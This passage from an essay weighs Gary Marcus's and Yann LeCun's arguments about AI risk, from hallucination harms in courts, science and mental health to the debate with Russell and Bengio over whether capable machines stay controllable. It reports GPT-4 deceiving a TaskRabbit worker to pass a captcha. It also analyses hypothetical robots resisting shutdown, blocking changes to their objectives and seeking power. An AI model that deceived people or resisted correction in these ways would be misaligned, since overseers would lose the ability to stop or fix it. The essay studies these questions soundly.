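Marcus concludes only that serious harm is possible, and his argument doesn't depend on his views about symbols or the limits of deep learning. He didn't claim to know how much harm to expect. He wrote that "we have no earthly idea" how likely the worst outcomes were, and that a 1% figure he had floated on Twitter was just a thought experiment.

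The unpredictability of the errors matters as much as their number. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, but that this isn't true of AI. A chatbot that writes an excellent summary of a real book may write an equally confident summary of a book that doesn't exist. Users therefore learn very little from its successes about when to distrust it.

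### Power as access

Marcus wrote that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often depends on access. His example was an idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world. A program that makes up invoices is a nuisance if it can only chat, but it could pay them if it had access to a company's bank account.

Marcus cited the start-up Adept as evidence that such access was coming. It had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any piece of software. Adept faded after Amazon hired its founders in 2024, but the idea became common, and many people now let AI agents read their email.

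He also pointed to a test that OpenAI had described when it released GPT-4. The model needed to get past a captcha, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. Researchers had carried out the steps on the website for the model, so it didn't act entirely on its own. But the test still illustrates his point, because the model got a person to do something it couldn't do itself.

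An AI system's access depends partly on its intelligence, so the two are less separate than the slogan implies. People give more access to software they find competent, and a capable agent may get into systems that nobody meant to open to it, as some agents did in 2026. Marcus's claim is most useful as a warning against judging risk by intelligence alone.

He also called LLMs a dress rehearsal for the stronger systems he expects one day. If companies can't control weak systems, he sees little reason to trust them with powerful ones. He was still calling LLMs a dress rehearsal in December 2025, when he told Axios that the problem with them is that "you can't really align them", meaning nobody can make them reliably do what people want.

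This is a little hard to reconcile with his belief that AGI will need a different design, since that design might be easier or harder to control. We can learn more from the rehearsal about the people involved, whose habits don't depend on how the software works. Companies have repeatedly released systems they could not fully control, and governments have mostly let them.

In the essay's most alarming and weakest passage, Marcus suggested that mass propaganda, together with terrorism assisted by LLMs, could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than covid-19. He quoted a new report from Europol, the European police agency, but the passages he chose were about phishing, impersonation and help with things like terrorist financing. He offered no evidence for the many steps between those uses and nuclear war.

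### How small error rates add up

An example with invented numbers shows why better models might not mean less harm. Suppose that chatbots give a billion answers a day, that 1% of the answers are wrong, and that people act on 1% of the wrong ones in a way that hurts someone. The number of harms per day is

1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100,000.

If engineers cut the error rate to a tenth and people respond by using chatbots ten times as much, the calculation becomes 10,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, which is still 100,000. A billion answers a day is plausible, since OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. The other two numbers are guesses, and nobody has measured them across all uses.

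The share of errors that do harm may also rise as the error rate falls, because people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. If fewer checks raised the share of harmful errors from 1% to 3%, there would be 300,000 harms a day after the tenfold improvement in the example, three times as many as before.

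The calculation counts a ruined dinner and a fatal dose of medicine as one harm each, and it leaves out the answers that help. According to figures from an OpenAI manager, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in April 2026, Americans who live at least half an hour's drive from a hospital send ChatGPT about 600,000 healthcare messages a week. Seven in ten health messages arrive when clinics are closed. Some of these people will get bad advice, but many might otherwise get no advice. The example also obscures the tenfold improvement in the safety of each answer, which is what an individual user cares about, though a regulator has more reason to care about the total.

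### Galactica

Marcus and LeCun had already argued about this kind of harm in November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. On November 15, Meta released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works. The company said the model could summarize research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. LeCun announced that users could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

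Many of Galactica's references were fake. Vice reported that it credited real scientists with papers they never wrote and linked to code repositories that did not exist. Galactica also wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about proteins. Marcus asked it for an article about himself and, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), found that 85% of it was wrong, though it all sounded plausible. The mistakes included his birthday, education and research interests.

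Greene (2022), a journalist at The Next Web, got Galactica to write papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass, which it recommended as a source of "dietary silicon". Yet its filters blocked some ordinary topics, returning nothing when the computer scientist Willie Agnew entered "AIDS" or "racism".

In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus wrote that high school students would love Galactica and that everyone else should be terrified. He soon called its release an "epochal event" and a possible "tipping point" in the spread of misinformation. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, had also tested it. He expected its text to slip into real journal submissions, where reviewers would struggle to detect it, and he feared an era of "deep scientific fakes". Meta took the demonstration offline on November 17, though researchers could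 still download the model.

LeCun was furious and tweeted that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing" Galactica, adding, "Happy?" The statistician Andrew Gelman criticized his reaction in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), and LeCun defended Galactica more fully in the comments. He called it a research project and said that scientists should think of it as a very good predictive keyboard. He said the team that built it had been so upset by the attacks that they took it down themselves. He thought the critics had greatly overestimated the risks and had not considered the benefits fairly. He also said that complaining about results like the one on crushed glass was a bit like wanting to ban kitchen knives because someone could stab people with them.

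Some of this is fair, since anyone who asks for an essay in praise of eating glass knows not to trust the result. But the comparison with knives doesn't apply to the invented references, which appeared when people used Galactica for its advertised purpose. The description "predictive keyboard" is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's announcement that it would write a whole paper. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, was more candid a year later. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), she said that Galactica fabricated less than other models, but that the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver "was too big".

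LeCun also wanted evidence that anyone had come to harm. In a letter to his readers, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (Ng, 2022), the computer scientist Andrew Ng reported LeCun's point that people had worried for years about misuse of language models that largely hadn't happened. Ng sympathized with the researchers but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the release. In August 2024, according to *Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024), LeCun said that language models had not hurt scientific publishing, "let alone destroyed" it, and had probably helped. He told Black that Black's criticism had killed Galactica. Black answered that LeCun had killed it himself by making such large claims for it.

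ChatGPT tested these forecasts on a much larger scale than Galactica could have. It also made things up, and within a year 100 million people were using it every week. Scientists adopted such tools quickly. By looking for words that chatbots overuse, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated in 2025 that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model. In January 2026, the detection company GPTZero reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those papers were around 1% of the ones it checked.

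Black was right that false references would get past reviewers, but science has survived them, as LeCun expected, and Marcus's "epochal event" looks like an exaggeration so far. LeCun's standard of waiting for proof of harm works when harm appears quickly and is easy to trace to its cause, but the harm from false claims scattered through the scientific literature is slow to appear and hard to trace.

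### False citations in court

Courts provide better evidence than journals because opposing lawyers have good reason to check citations and judges record what they find. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin now keeps a public list of similar decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin).

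The list has grown very fast. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025) counted 129 cases in 12 countries around May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by late December, about 90% of them from that year. The legal technology company Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

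A separate Canadian count shows a similar pattern. Lawyers writing in Law360 Canada (2026) searched every public decision by Canadian courts and tribunals for mentions of fictitious cases. They found seven such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a rate of about 125 a year. In 82 of these 111 decisions, the court found or presumed that AI was to blame.

Part of the growth must come from judges and opposing lawyers knowing what to look for. But the numbers rose while chatbots were getting more accurate, as one would expect from the harm-volume example if use grew faster than accuracy. Specialized tools have not solved the problem either. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to research tools that look up real documents before answering. The tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, as UNC Law Library's *Handling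 Hallucinations* (2026) notes, though current products may do better.

Some lawyers still don't check their citations, though they know they should. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that false citations keep appearing despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses on the use of AI.

The harm in most of these cases is fairly small. The judge finds the false citation, the court loses some time, and the lawyer is fined or embarrassed. Two thousand cases are also a tiny fraction of the world's lawsuits. The more worrying cases are those where nobody catches the false precedent and it affects the outcome, and these don't appear on Charlotin's list. The evidence is strong that unreliable AI causes frequent trouble in a profession that ought to know better, but much weaker that the trouble is serious.

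### Chatbots and self-harm

Marcus's most accurate warning was a prediction he wrote for *Wired* in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, that the following year would bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot. In March 2023, newspapers reported that a Belgian father had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) records that he had become consumed by fears about climate change and that the chatbot had reportedly encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

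In a Q&A he published that April, Marcus wrote that nobody could fully establish the cause of the man's death, and that the chatbot was certainly not wholly responsible, because the man was already vulnerable. But he also noted that the widow was convinced her husband would still be alive without the chatbot, and he pointed to a transcript of the final conversation. He thought any competent therapist reading it would have seen an immediate danger and urged the man to get help. He expected more such cases, perhaps "hundreds or thousands", because companies were releasing chatbots so quickly and with so little regulation.

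More cases followed. Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots* now lists both suicides and killings, though far fewer than hundreds. Families have sued several companies, and OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued it in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". These are still allegations, and the companies dispute that their products caused the deaths.

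Counts alone can't show whether chatbots cause suicides. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in any given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to about 1.2 million people. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 1,400 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would have talked to it about suicide beforehand, and it may have helped other users stay alive.

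This is why the transcripts matter so much in the lawsuits. They can show whether a chatbot urged someone to get help, or encouraged them and kept the conversation going. Even a damning transcript doesn't prove that the person would otherwise have lived, but courts routinely deal with that kind of uncertainty in medical negligence cases. The same numbers also show why Marcus worried about scale. If a chatbot responds badly to even 1% of 1.2 million people in a week, that is 12,000 people at a very dangerous moment.

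### Fraud

Marcus thought errors hardly matter to criminals, because someone who sends a hundred thousand fraudulent emails doesn't care if some are nonsense. He also expected AI to make deception much cheaper. In his December 2022 essay *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, he noted that Russian troll farms had spent over $1 million a month during the 2016 American election, whereas a buyer could now own a custom language model for less than $500,000.

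Experiments support him on fraud. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click on the link. Emails by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails from an AI system that researched each target and wrote the message with no human help. The AI emails cost a fraction as much as the experts' emails, and the models in the experiment are now more than two years old.

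Marcus's warning about scams has largely come true, and cases are easy to find. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was an AI-generated fake. Nobody can say with confidence how much AI has added to the world's fraud, because the victim of a phishing email rarely learns whether a person or an AI wrote it, and fraud was growing before chatbots existed.

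### Misinformation and elections

Marcus worried more about propaganda. In *The Atlantic* in March 2023, he warned of an "information-sphere disaster", with armies of sophisticated bots spreading falsehoods. The Atlantic's *AI's 'Fog of War'* (2023) quoted the passage back to him later that year. In *The long shadow of GPT* (Marcus), the first concern he listed was that governments and extremists would mass-produce authoritative-sounding misinformation to try to sway elections.

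In 2016, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described Russian propaganda as a "firehose" that aims to leave people unsure what to believe. Such propaganda relies on volume and doesn't need to be consistent, so Marcus plausibly concluded that hallucinations would be "not an obstacle, but a virtue" to the propagandists.

Research has backed up parts of this, and suggests that errors don't greatly hinder AI systems in changing people's minds. Josh Goldstein and colleagues took real propaganda articles from covert foreign campaigns, had GPT-3 write others on the same themes, and tested both on 8,221 Americans. Among people who read no article, 24% agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the real propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was a mediocre model. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults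 discuss political issues with chatbots, and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

More people could vote in 2024 than in any earlier year, and AI disrupted the elections less than many commentators had expected. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral AI-generated falsehoods in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, and saw no sign that any of them changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, studied 78 cases of political AI content from elections around the world. In half of them nobody was trying to deceive, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

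Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted something like this in 2023, in *Misinformation reloaded?* They argued that the supply of false stories already far exceeds the demand. Most people see little misinformation, and those who seek it out can find as much as they want. A false story also needs an audience, and language models make writing cheaper without making it easier to get attention. Marcus's comparison with the troll farms overlooked this, since producing text was only part of what the troll farms paid for.

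His forecast about volume was still right. In early 2023, in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness* (Marcus), he warned of "rings of fake websites". NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted 49 unreliable AI-generated news sites that May and more than 1,200 two years later. This growth doesn't seem to have had much effect on how people voted, at least up to 2024. Chatbots have become more persuasive since then and far more people talk to them about politics, so that may not hold for later elections.

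Marcus also feared a general loss of trust, which is harder to test. Some evidence comes from experiments that Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained some support when the report was in writing, but not when there was video. That excuse may become more believable as people learn of more fakes.

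### What he ranked highest

In his April 2023 answers, Marcus expected misinformation that undermines democracy, large-scale cybercrime and the disruption of employment to matter more than bad medical and psychiatric advice from chatbots. So far the evidence for harm from misinformation is weaker than he expected, while bad chatbot advice, which he ranked lowest, has led to state lawsuits and has a list of named victims. This may partly be because a death is easier to identify than a slow decline in trust, which could still be important even though it is hard to see.

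Another of his forecasts came true, but not for the reason he gave. In December 2022 he warned that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, might die under a flood of bad answers from ChatGPT. The site banned such answers, and its traffic collapsed anyway. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and found that its activity fell by about 25% in six months. Programmers had started asking ChatGPT instead. It was useful enough to replace the site, which Marcus's account of an unreliable tool gave no reason to expect.

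### Can a system be too weak to be dangerous?

Stack Overflow's decline points to a difficulty for Marcus, who says that language models are unreliable and overrated but also that they threaten society. If the models were as bad as he says, people, including criminals, would presumably stop using them, and the models could do little damage. In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton similarly accused skeptics of offering "phony comforts" by calling AI fake when the evidence showed that it was real and dangerous.

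In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called this a false choice. He listed things that a stupid AI can do, such as producing propaganda and deepfakes, and said that a system known to hallucinate could end up choosing targets for weapons. One does not have to be a skeptic to agree that the harm has begun. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini thinks that language models may transform the world within a few years, and he writes in *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) that they "are already harming people today".

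An unreliable system can be dangerous partly because usefulness and safety depend on different things. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time is well worth using for a first draft, but the other 5% causes damage where nobody checks. People kept using ChatGPT after it made up court cases because it was so helpful with everything else.

Criminals also face different odds from honest users. In LeCun's error formula, a long answer is right only if every step is right. A fraudster who tries many victims needs only one attempt to succeed. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

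1 − (1 − p)^n.

If only one attempt in a thousand works, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 attempts give more than 99%. A tool with that success rate would be worthless to a doctor but quite valuable to a fraudster, who loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

The same arithmetic supports the objection when it comes to catastrophe. Making a dangerous pathogen takes a long series of steps that must all go right, and someone who relies on a mediocre model for each one will probably fail. With a 90% chance of getting each step right, the chance of completing 50 steps is about 0.5%. An expert could catch many of the errors but would also need less help. Mediocre AI is therefore well suited to fraud and other crimes where repeated failures do the criminal little harm, but not to causing the mass deaths that Marcus imagined at the end of his chain of events.

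By late 2026, the best models were better than mediocre at writing code and finding flaws in software, which made them more useful for crimes that take many steps. This progress counts against Marcus's forecasts about what AI can do, but it makes his warnings about criminals more plausible.

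## LeCun's argument that capable machines can be kept under control

LeCun often gives two reasons together for not fearing AI. Park (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes him as saying in Seoul on October 12, 2026 that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. LeCun added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

LeCun's claim about today's AI gets weaker with every advance, but his claim about safety standards could hold even for machines much cleverer than people. He needs the second claim because he expects such machines. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain. He says that "we will still be their boss", and expects scientists to direct them much as a professor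 directs PhD students.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

LeCun made this argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so being intelligent doesn't determine what the goal is. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which favored those that survived and reproduced. Among our primate ancestors, the clever ones often did so by dominating others. Machines didn't evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a desire to dominate.

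LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

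The animals do show that intelligence doesn't always bring a drive to dominate, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine must crave power because it is clever. But the fact that evolution gave animals a survival instinct doesn't show that nothing else could produce similar behavior. Evolution also gave birds their wings, and airplanes, which didn't evolve, have wings because anything that flies in that way needs them.

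In the essay, LeCun and Zador accepted that AI could do serious harm. They wrote that people would almost certainly turn it into a weapon, and they worried about failures in life-critical uses and about dangers nobody had foreseen. They cited a prediction that 47% of American jobs might eventually disappear, and expected inequality to grow unless governments changed their taxes and spending. But they doubted that machines would take over of their own accord. In their worst case, armies of superintelligent robots would fight a third world war, and "we will have only ourselves to blame" because the robots would still be following human orders.

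### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds replied that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. An AI told to make money on the stock market would resist being shut down, he wrote, because it makes no money while it is off. This idea, which also applies to acquiring resources, is called instrumental convergence. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

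Russell described a tiny decision problem. A robot gets a reward of 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it doesn't. A person in the room may switch it off before it gets there, with probability p. The robot also has a button that disables the person. If it simply sets off for the coffee, its expected reward is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

If the robot presses the button first, nobody can stop it, and its expected reward is 1. Pressing is better whenever p is above zero. With p = 0.01, the expected reward is 0.99 without pressing and 1 with it, so the robot disables the person to gain 0.01.

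The robot avoids the off switch because a robot that is off delivers no coffee, an outcome that scores 0, and not because it fears death or dislikes people. This was Russell's whole point, which he called "a simple mathematical observation".

Zador asked who had decided that attacking people was the best solution, since in the real world they would fight back. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly the natural choice. To add his objection to the example, suppose that pressing the button reduces the robot's payoff by c, perhaps because other people retaliate. Pressing is then worth 1 − c, and the robot does it only if c is less than p. A weak robot would leave people alone, but this protection shrinks as robots get stronger, and it doesn't rule out gentler ways of staying on. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot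 could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers were trying to avoid that too.

Alex Turner, who was then working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking, later criticized both sides. Russell had shown that disabling the person was optimal in one invented setting, and Zador had described settings where it wasn't. Turner thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given a particular environment and a range of goals the machine might have. For real systems, the question might be how likely a machine is to learn such behavior. He did agree with LeCun and Zador on one point, that people choose the machine's objective and needn't choose one that rewards power.

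A simple count shows how his approach works. Suppose a robot that goes off ends up in one particular state, while a robot that stays on can reach any one of k other final states. Give each of these k + 1 states a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that staying on is optimal is

k / (k + 1).

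With three other states, the chance that staying on is the better choice is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%. Staying on is usually better because it keeps more options open. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind, which show that instrumental convergence extends well beyond Russell's example. But their results assume that goals are picked at random and that agents act perfectly. Engineers don't pick goals at random and trained networks are rarely optimal, so the results don't establish how likely a real system is to seek power.

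### Safeguards, corrections and defending machines

LeCun said he understood Russell's argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but so "ridiculously stupid" that they gave them objectives without safeguards. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody builds them.

In the coffee example, a safeguard is a penalty H for harming the person, which makes pressing the button worth 1 − H. If H is 1,000, the robot compares −999 with 0.99 and leaves the person alone. So LeCun was right that one extra term solves the problem as Russell stated it.

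The penalty covers only one action, though. The robot can still gain by locking the door, cutting the wire to the switch or telling the person that the coffee machine is on fire. Designers can add penalties for these actions, but only if they anticipate them. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that there are too many such exceptions to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before the list is complete.

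A more general fix would be to give the robot a reward s when someone switches it off. Setting off for the coffee is then worth (1 − p) + ps. If s is less than 1, the robot still does better by avoiding the switch. If s is more than 1, it does better by getting someone to use the switch, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If s is exactly 1, the robot is indifferent to being switched off, so it has no reason to keep the switch working.

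Russell preferred to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the person with probability 0.9, but −5 with probability 0.1, because a doctor may have forbidden it. A robot that delivers the coffee regardless can expect

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

If the robot lets the person switch it off whenever the coffee is unwelcome, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so it does better by its own measure if it leaves the switch alone. This depends on people using the switch sensibly and on the robot staying unsure whether the coffee is welcome. If it became certain that the coffee was welcome, it would again have a reason to disable the switch.

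LeCun's better argument is that people can correct a machine's objective. He wrote that nobody can predict all the effects of a set of incentives, so people must be able to change the objective and must do so whenever bad effects appear. Parents and lawmakers have always done this with humans, and he expected it to be easier with machines because engineers "can physically modify their firmware". He gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

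Russell said this "makes my point for me". Facebook's software wasn't superintelligent, but it was powerful because it reached billions of people, and the company had still given it the wrong objective. Both men's accounts were accurate, since the company made a serious mistake and was later able to correct it. They disagreed about whether people would still be able to correct such a mistake with a much more capable machine.

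Bengio pressed LeCun on this, arguing that as machines and organizations become more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and cause more harm when they do, which leaves less time to react. LeCun's comparison with aircraft has the same problem. He pointed out that early jetliners lost their wings, and engineers did learn from those crashes, but each crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. The comparison is reassuring only if AI's failures also stay small enough to learn from.

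Correction also works only if the machine allows it. A robot that expects less reward under a new objective has an incentive to block the change, for the same reason that the coffee robot has an incentive to disable the person. LeCun himself suggested that his real disagreement with Russell might be over the risk of accidentally building a machine that has a bad objective, cannot be modified, and is powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio thought the disagreement might be about tolerance for risk, with LeCun and Zador satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the objectives right and Russell unwilling to accept the remaining 0.1% risk.

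LeCun proposed, as a last resort, a second machine built solely to stop the first. With similar computing power it would "win every time", he wrote, because specialized machines always beat general ones. That is roughly true of chess, where the rules limit what either side can do. But a machine guarding against a rogue AI would have to cover every route an attacker might take, which is a fairly general job. Russell found the proposal "frankly terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the defending machines would carry weapons and could have faulty objectives of their own. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other machines.

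His remaining replies are less persuasive. He noted that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true for a single cup, but many useful jobs, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee, never end, so the robot would always have a reason to protect itself. He also said that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. This is true, but a program can be copied to many computers, so attacking one of them might not stop it.

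### A machine built around its objectives

Since 2022 LeCun has given a more specific answer, which he calls objective-driven AI. LeCun (2023), in slides for a talk at MIT, divides the machine into modules. One estimates the current state of the world, and another sets up the rest for the task. The core is the planner from his 2022 paper, which scores the predicted results of the machine's actions.

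For safety, what matters is the score. Call the predicted states of the world s_1, s_2 and so on up to s_T. In simplified form, the machine looks for the actions that minimize

total cost = task cost + the sum over all steps t of [g_1(s_t) + g_2(s_t) + …].

The task cost is low when the machine does its job well. Each g is a guardrail, which adds nothing when the machine follows a rule and a large amount when it would break one. LeCun's examples, which The Decoder reported in August 2025, range from broad principles such as obedience to humans and empathy to simple rules such as "Don't run people over". Another rule forbids a robot from swinging its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife.

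A robot that has to carry a knife across a kitchen might have a task cost of 1 for every second it takes. The direct route takes five seconds but brings the knife close to the cook, which adds a guardrail cost of 1,000, for a total of 1,005. Waiting for the cook to move brings the time to 20 seconds and the total to only 20, so the robot waits, even if nobody trained it on a kitchen like this one.

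The main attraction of LeCun's design is that a guardrail applies to every plan the machine considers. Companies mostly make LLMs safer by training them on examples of good and bad answers, and LeCun told Manyika that there are always many rare prompts this training hasn't covered. He wants to "hardwire the architecture" so that a system can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within its guardrails, according to a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a report on one of his 2025 talks, describes him again comparing the resulting risk to that of air travel.

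The guarantee covers only the world as the robot perceives and predicts it. Its perception and world model are both trained networks, and they can be wrong. If its camera mistakes the cook for a coat on a hook, the knife rule adds nothing to the direct route's cost of five, and the robot takes that route. Rules about distance and speed are also easier to implement than rules about obedience or empathy, which no sensor measures.

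Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, develops this objection in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). In the 2022 paper, LeCun puts the machine's basic drives in a fixed module called the intrinsic cost. A second, trainable module called the critic learns to predict that cost. LeCun suggests the drives might include hunger (a low battery), pain, curiosity, pleasure in human company and praise, and discomfort at human suffering.

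Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity would each give the machine a reason to take control of its situation. If it dislikes running low on charge and people might decline to recharge it, it would do better to find a way to recharge without asking. Leaving out these three drives would not solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a goal as innocent as designing a better solar cell can make gaining power useful.

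Byrnes is even more doubtful about the kind drives, because nobody knows how to write them. LeCun's paper describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at the method. Perhaps people would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame for whether nearby humans were happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would then train a network on the ratings and lock it into the intrinsic cost. But a room full of people strapped to beds, on a permanent heroin drip and thanking the machine, might get an almost perfect score. The machine might also find that films with certain strange textures score higher than any real person's happiness. A planner that searches for the lowest cost is in effect also searching for mistakes in the scoring. The critic can also misjudge situations unlike any it has met.

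Byrnes accepts that LeCun was sketching a vision and that everything in such a paper needs more work, but he doesn't think this part can wait. If someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and left its attitude toward humans as a detail for later, he writes, people would want that settled before the project went any further. He isn't sure the problem can be solved. One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might deal with Byrnes's objections. Russell had gone further in 2019, saying there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine.

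LeCun's design is also hard to reconcile with his replies to Russell. In 2019 he relied on people's ability to change a machine's objective quickly. In his 2022 paper he says that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable", closed to learning and to outside modification, so that the machine doesn't drift toward bad behavior. This would prevent corrections to bad guardrails as well as tampering with good ones. LeCun can reply that the critic remains trainable, and that engineers can always build a corrected successor. But using a successor means replacing the machine, and a machine with goals may have a reason to resist that.

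### Whether AI should have goals at all

Bengio has since moved toward a very different solution. He told Fortune (2026) that he felt "desperate" in 2023 about where AI was heading, but that his work at LawZero, the research organization he founded, has made him "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. His idea, which he calls Scientist AI, is a system that understands the world without wanting anything in it. The laws of physics predict where a ball will land without favoring any spot, and Bengio (2025) argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that an AI system could make predictions in the same way. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows.) His method marks verified facts in the training data differently from things that people merely said, so that users can ask what the system believes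 rather than what a person would say. He thinks such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

In June 2026, Bengio, Ghosn and colleagues gave a formal argument for this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that training a system to bring about outcomes can produce goal-directed behavior that its designers never specified.

LeCun rejected the idea in February 2026, after Bengio had presented it at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. In a post reproduced on the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, he wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", but thought this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text. LeCun recommended giving AI systems goals and making them incapable of anything except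 pursuing those goals within the guardrails, which he called "the exact opposite of Yoshua's" recommendation.

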